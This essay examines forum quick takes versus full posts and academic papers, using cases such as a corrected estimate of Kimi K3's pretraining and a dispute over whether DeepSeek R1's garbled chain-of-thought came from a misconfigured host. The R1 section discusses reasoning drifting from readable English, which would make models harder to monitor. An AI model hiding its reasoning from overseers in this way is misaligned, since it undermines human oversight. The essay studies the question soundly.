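Some users think the labels don't go far enough. In *Wholly AI-generated posts should not be allowed on the EA Forum*, a daily reader complains of 15 to 20 new posts a day, most with long, vague titles. The reader wants to give genuine newcomers a chance but can't find them among the AI posts. One commenter replied that they worked more than 60 hours a week and wrote slowly, so they often had to choose between developing an idea with a chatbot and not posting it.

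This repeats the barrier argument, except that the rough idea reaches readers as a long post. Writing a post normally takes far longer than reading it, so length is some evidence of effort, but a chatbot can add length with little effort from the author. Another commenter suggested posting an interesting idea as a quick take instead of using it as a prompt, since any reader who wants an AI's elaboration can ask for one. The busy author could still publish, and readers could judge the idea in a minute.

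## Whether quick takes are legible and rigorous enough

Critics of quick takes complain that they are hard to find, follow and cite, which is a problem of legibility, and that their claims haven't been tested enough, which is a problem of rigour. These problems need different remedies, because writing a take more clearly or giving it a title doesn't make its claims true or fix a bad experiment.

### Finding and citing a take

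A take has no title, so readers can't tell what it is about until they start reading. When Hasselblad announced the EA Forum's new design in 2023, user Howie Lempel replied that he often looked for a big title to click before remembering to use a small icon in the corner. Takes are also awkward to cite. A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours*, an essay about the strange language in some models' reasoning, supported a claim with the raw address of a comment on Greenblatt's page. The address contains Greenblatt's username and a string of random letters, so readers have to open it to find out what the evidence is.

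Takes have no topic tags either, so someone who follows a subject through its tag won't come across them. Search also works less well for takes than for posts. Browsing an author's page isn't much easier, because it mixes subjects. Greenblatt's page includes technical claims about training, a list of policy organizations worth working for, and a joke about an economist and a futurist in a bar.

### Writing for people who lack the context

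Readers who find a take may still be unable to follow it. In his take on Kimi K3, Greenblatt places the model, "as a pretrain", somewhere between "4.8 and Mythos". He expects readers to know that 4.8 and Mythos are two of Anthropic's Claude models, and that a pretrain is a model after the first stage of training, when it has only learned to predict text.

All writers leave some things unstated. In a take from January 2025, which he reprints on his *Notes* page, Tan uses the example "John went to the restaurant. He ordered a burger." Readers assume that "he" is John and that he ordered at that restaurant. Tan was writing about AI models, which may know so much that they leave out steps no human could fill in, but specialists also leave out steps that outsiders can't fill in.

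In 2023 the LessWrong writer Kross argued that alignment researchers can rely on shared knowledge much less than other scientists can. Biologists can tell someone who rejects evolution to read a textbook, but alignment researchers don't agree on the basics, and Kross thought everyone in the field was severely wrong about at least one core thing. Kross therefore wanted writers to spell out every step, link to their assumptions, explain each concept in several ways and draw diagrams, even "to the point of self-parody". Kross was reacting to a post that asked how to make Yudkowsky stop doing something obviously bad without saying what it was. The poster explained only in a comment, after somebody asked.

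A text that follows all this advice is no longer quick. In October 2023 Kross added a note acknowledging that the essay hadn't mentioned how to post half-baked ideas. Kross recommended sharing them on a chat server, in a document sent to a friend, through LessWrong's feedback service, in a post with "Half-Baked Idea" in the title, or as shortform. Kross had also acknowledged in an earlier note that clarity matters less within a small group whose members already share assumptions.

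Whether rewriting is worth the effort depends partly on how many people will read the result. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten hours of rewriting saves each reader 45 seconds. It would take 800 readers for the total time saved to equal the time the author spent. With 200 readers, the author spends ten hours to save readers a total of two and a half. With 8,000, readers save 100 hours, a net gain of 90.

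The answer changes if the author would otherwise publish nothing. Suppose the rough version is worth two minutes to each reader, net of reading time. With 8,000 readers, it is worth about 267 hours, and a rewritten version about 357. A forum that insists on the rewrite gains 90 hours if the author complies and loses 267 if the author gives up, so insisting is worthwhile only if authors comply more than about three-quarters of the time. With 800 readers, insisting never helps, because the rewrite only breaks even.

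This calculation leaves out readers who can't follow the rough version at all. Getting nothing from it is much worse for them than losing 45 seconds.

### The debate over academic publication

David Krueger, an AI researcher in a university computer science department, was mainly concerned about those lost readers. In 2023 he posted a stylized account of his conversations with AI safety researchers outside academia. In it, he tells them to write up their work properly and submit it to machine-learning venues. They answer that everyone they want to talk to already works with them. When he points out that strangers might have valuable expertise, they say that they don't know how to write such papers, and then that nobody has the time or wants to. Krueger concluded that their funding should depend on producing legible work.

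Krueger also had a suspicion, which he called cynical, that not publishing gives researchers a "moat", because anyone who wants to work on the topic has to talk to them and nobody more skilled shows that they are wrong. He said he wasn't accusing anyone of bad motives. One commenter didn't see how there could be a moat when anyone can follow a link to a free forum post, whereas journals often charge for access.

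Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher whose work draws on neuroscience, replied that writing papers takes time away from research and isn't worth it for everyone. He thought aiming for a conference could halve the useful work done on some projects. He had published no peer-reviewed alignment papers in two years of full-time work, but he was confident that far more neuroscientists knew his ideas than if he had spent that time on journal articles. He said that authors whose papers he had read closely sometimes told him he might be the first to do so, apart from their collaborators and the referees.

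David Manheim, who writes for both journals and forums, thought Byrnes was unusually good at reaching people but that most researchers would do better with a more formal record. He argued that it is easy to believe you are making progress when reviewers would quickly find that your work repeats something you haven't read, or that you haven't thought it through. He found that his own thinking had to be clearer when he wrote for review. He recommended starting with preprints, papers made public before or without peer review, which avoid most of the burden but bring less feedback. Even so, two pieces of forum research that he had helped turn into preprints needed substantial rewriting and expansion.

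Other participants partly supported Krueger on legibility. One had shown forum articles to people in machine learning, who tended to assume that an unknown author was unknown for a reason. Some couldn't even call an article wrong, because they weren't sure what it meant. A researcher in mainstream machine learning disliked academic writing but often found LessWrong research even harder to understand. Someone who had just moved from neuroscience to LessWrong disagreed, calling the wait for peer review an "insane slowdown" and arguing that public comments produce far more analysis than experts' private discussions of papers.

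These criticisms were all about forum posts, and they apply more strongly to quick takes, because a post at least has a title and usually an introduction. The "moat" is also more plausible for quick takes, since a free link doesn't help a stranger who has no way of knowing it exists.

Some later comments favoured Krueger. One returning commenter reported significant movement towards academic publication over the previous two years, but still considered Krueger's point neglected. Another, who had earlier defended the non-publishers' sincerity, now wrote that the plan had always been to do the research first and tell the world when the time was right, and that "now we are out of time so the time is right".

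### Greenblatt's estimate of Kimi K3

Manheim's worry about unchecked work applies to a take that Greenblatt posted in July 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, and Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described alarm in Washington that China was quickly catching up with America. In blind tests, developers had preferred K3 to every leading American model for building website front ends.

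Greenblatt, who was more measured, guessed that K3 was about as useful overall as Claude Opus 4.8, and that its pretraining was roughly halfway between that of Opus 4.8 and the stronger Claude Mythos. He then realized that this was hard to reconcile with the quality of Moonshot's earlier models, and ran some quick tests. The results suggested that K3's pretraining was about halfway between that of the much older Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, or about 10 months behind Anthropic. Because he thought the tests understated the benefit of better training data, he settled on an estimate that K3's pretraining was about as good as Opus 4.5's, or about 8 months behind.

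In a reply to his own take, he called the original claim "significantly too bullish". The correction also changed his explanation of K3's success. If the pretraining was weaker than he had thought, more of the model's ability had to come from elsewhere, and he now put more weight on distillation, training a model on a stronger model's output.

Greenblatt could have run the tests before he posted, since they were quick. But he had marked the claim that turned out to be wrong with "probably" and a question mark, so careful readers had some warning. The new estimate is also uncertain. One commenter asked which tests he had used and doubted that anyone could easily separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training.

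Greenblatt also edited the take, striking out the old estimate and adding the new one. Later readers can see both, although a plain-text copy loses the strike-through and runs the two together. Outside LessWrong, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gives only the corrected estimate in his roundup *On Kimi K3*. He also explains that it was based on mathematics done without written reasoning, a detail missing from Greenblatt's announcement of the results. Mowshowitz was writing before 27 July, Moonshot's own deadline for releasing the model's weights, so the correction came within eleven days of the launch.

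People who read the take early and never returned may still believe the first estimate. Nobody has published figures on how many readers come back to a take, and votes don't reliably push a correction to the top. In the village idiot exchange, Shlegeris's mistaken retraction had more karma than the comment that corrected it.

### The dispute over DeepSeek R1

The next error came from a paper and took longer to correct. In another take, Greenblatt observed that Anthropic models' chains of thought are written in much the same style as their answers, while OpenAI models' chains of thought look very different from their answers. Commenters began to argue about whether rewarding a model only for correct answers makes its reasoning drift away from readable English, which would make models harder to monitor.

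One commenter cited *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, a paper by a researcher who posts as Jozdien. It reported that R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, often fills its reasoning with random words and nonsensical phrases before giving a coherent answer. The blogger nostalgebraist, who had used R1 a lot, was sceptical. R1's weights are public, so many companies can run it. Jozdien had used OpenRouter, which passes requests on to those companies, and nostalgebraist suspected that the gibberish came from one that had set the model up badly.

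Jozdien replied that, as he remembered it, the readable reasoning had come from companies running a compressed version of R1, which suggested that the gibberish was R1's genuine output. nostalgebraist added a note to the original comment saying that this reply cast doubt on it. In April 2026 nostalgebraist added a second note pointing to "more conclusive evidence" in a full post.

For that post, *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), nostalgebraist ran Jozdien's code again with a different company hosting the model. The test used 100 difficult science questions, with three attempts at each. A second AI model scored the reasoning, giving higher scores to less legible text. The results differed sharply:

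| | Original host | New host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Answers correct | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Answers incorrect | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The remaining answers were partly correct. With the new host, no reasoning scored above 5. In the original run, between a fifth and almost a third scored 7 or more, depending on whether one uses nostalgebraist's recount or the paper's figure.

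The accuracy figures are the strongest evidence that the original host wasn't running R1 properly. On the questions that had produced the least legible reasoning, the error rate fell from 78% to 48% when another host ran the model, which would be hard to explain if the original setup had been sound. Compression doesn't explain the difference, because both hosts seem to have used the same kind. DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its own service, so nobody can compare either host with an official version. But another reader reported similar trouble reproducing the original result in the comments on the post.

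Jozdien found the new evidence convincing and accepted that his paper didn't support some of its claims. He partly blamed the format, because he had never written up results as a paper before and had subconsciously felt that the claims ought to be substantial and clean. He had aimed for claims that were "defensible to reviewers" when he should have tested which companies were running R1 properly. In hindsight, he thought the paper should have been a mildly interesting blog post about some of the results.

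This is only one case, but it counts against the idea that academic publication automatically makes work more rigorous. The paper is listed on the website of NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, yet a sceptical forum user found the fault. The user's comment raised the right suspicion, but it took much more work to provide the evidence in a full post.

Early readers of the original comment, who saw only the first note, would have concluded that nostalgebraist was probably wrong. Anyone who reads the comment now can see the doubt, the reply and the later evidence in one place.

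The wider argument about illegible reasoning remains open. Jozdien thought that much of the case for it held up without his R1 results. A commenter on that side later returned to Greenblatt's thread with newly released reasoning from OpenAI's o3. The worst repetitive nonsense was much rarer before o3's safety training than after it. This surprised the commenter and suggested that rewarding correct answers wasn't the main cause.

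By then the discussion had spread over several threads. One reader read many of the comments and followed their links, but still couldn't work out what the evidence was. The main evidence this reader knew of was Jozdien's evaluation. Poor legibility made the lack of rigour harder to see, because few people would notice how much of the argument depended on one faulty experiment.

### Remedies in use

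The easiest remedy is an epistemic status note. Tan opened his take about what models leave unsaid by saying he wasn't fully happy with how he had developed the idea but thought it made a useful point. Readers can use a note like this to judge how far to trust a claim, but it doesn't test the claim or make it clearer to newcomers. One forum user also suggested labels for a text's purpose, such as "trying to clarify" and "just getting an idea out there".

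Expanding a take into a full post can improve both rigour and legibility. Tan's account of how he writes papers shows why. He first lists everything he did in order. Then he works out which claims he can make and arranges the evidence under them, which is usually when he discovers he needs to repeat experiments or design new ones. An author who posts a take after the first step may never discover this. One LessWrong user wanted a simple way to convert a take into a post, and a reaction readers could use to request a full post.

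Tan has added titles to some of his quick takes. The *Notes* page on his website lists them with the date, karma score and a link to the original on LessWrong, so other people can refer to a take such as "Superhuman latent knowledge" by name. But the page leaves out his other takes, and readers have to find it first.

Some authors publish rough ideas as full posts and label them clearly. In *Alignment Stream of Thought*, a LessWrong series of such posts, each idea still gets its own title and page. The author had been spending far too much time editing, much of it "staring at a screen frowning at framings", and wanted to publish small ideas before fully working them out. The author warns readers in the introduction to expect low-to-middling confidence in any conclusions.

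AI companies also publish informal research. Anthropic and OpenAI have blogs for it, while Google DeepMind's safety researchers mostly post it directly on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. One DeepMind researcher argued that a separate blog mainly attaches the company's brand to the work. He saw this as a drawback for informal results because the brand can bring more readers to weak research as well as strong. When a user asked OpenAI to copy its blog posts to the forums, where more alignment researchers would see them, an employee agreed to arrange it.

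For at least one paper, Google DeepMind's researchers wrote two summaries, a LessWrong post for safety specialists and a blog post for machine-learning researchers with some interest in the subject. This gives outsiders the context Krueger wanted them to have, and specialists don't have to read through it. But few authors will write everything twice for an idea they may soon abandon.
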